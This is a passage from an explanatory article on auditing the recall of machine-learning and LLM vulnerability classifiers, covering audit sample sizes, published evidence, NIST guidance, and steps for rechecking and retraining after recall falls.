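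The random sample is the more useful check, because the number of bugs can also fall when developers make fewer mistakes. It also takes far fewer reviews for bug reports than for code. If there were 300 misses among roughly 28,800 reports labelled "not security", a random sample of 300 reports would contain about three misses on average and none only about 4% of the time. An equally informative audit of the 94,625 functions labelled safe would need about 3,000 reviews.

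Outsiders can't repeat the test because Microsoft's data are closed, but *Early Detection of Security-Relevant Bug Reports using Machine Learning* (2021) tested the same idea on other data. Its best F1 score was 0.71 with only the titles of bug reports, compared with 0.97 with the full reports. A system that performs well on one company's reports may therefore do much worse on another's if it receives less text.

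### Thin evidence for tools that read code

EPSS and Microsoft's classifier both deal with problems that somebody has already found. There is much less public evidence about how operators count the vulnerabilities missed by tools that search code. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard measures precision, and Snyk's recall figures come from ten small applications. Empirical Security publishes coverage figures for its commercial model, but that model, like EPSS, predicts attacks on known vulnerabilities.

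The practitioners surveyed by Kholoosi and colleagues verify AI output with expert review, other tools and tests, but these methods mostly check what a tool reported. Companies may well audit their "safe" labels without publishing the results, so the lack of public figures is not evidence that nobody does it.

Official guidance on monitoring leaves most of the details open. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in production and plan how they will override, repair or retire them. This supports the case for outcome monitoring. But the framework covers all kinds of AI systems and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so it doesn't specify how many "safe" functions a security team should audit or what recall is too low for a vulnerability classifier.

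### What to do after an alarm

When an audit or a planted test suggests that recall has fallen, the team should stop treating "safe" labels as final for the affected code. People then have to review changes to that code as they would without the classifier, though the "vulnerable" labels can still help them decide what to read first. If the problem seems limited to one imported project, the team can keep using the classifier elsewhere, provided that it still catches planted cases from the other projects.

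The team should then look for the cause, because retraining the model on faulty inputs from a broken script or a missing data feed could make matters worse.

Restoring manual review protects only future changes, so the team also needs to recheck code that the classifier has already cleared. The date of the last successful test limits how far back to go. If the team tests the classifier with planted cases every month and developers change 20 functions a day, it has about 600 functions to recheck, which takes 100 hours at 10 minutes each. If the last test was a year ago, it has about 7,300. The team can start with code that handles network input, functions that scored just below the threshold and anything a different tool flags, but it should include some random functions to catch mistakes the classifier made with high confidence.

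The reviewers' decisions provide new labels for retraining the classifier. The retraining data should include functions that the classifier labelled safe, but the team has to keep some of the newly labelled code out of training for the next test. A team that uses a commercial LLM auditor usually can't retrain it, but can change the prompt, the tools or the model and repeat the same tests.

Before relying on the labels again, the team should test the new version on fresh cases from the unfamiliar code and on older code, where retraining may have made it worse. The team also has to choose the threshold again. If the classifier is to replace manual audits and testing that find 60% of the vulnerabilities, as in the earlier example, its recall has to be clearly above 60%. Flagging 16 of 20 planted vulnerabilities is not enough evidence of this, because the 95% confidence interval for recall runs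 from about 56% to 94%. With 80 of 100, the lower end is about 71%, which would be enough if the planted vulnerabilities are as hard to find as the real ones.
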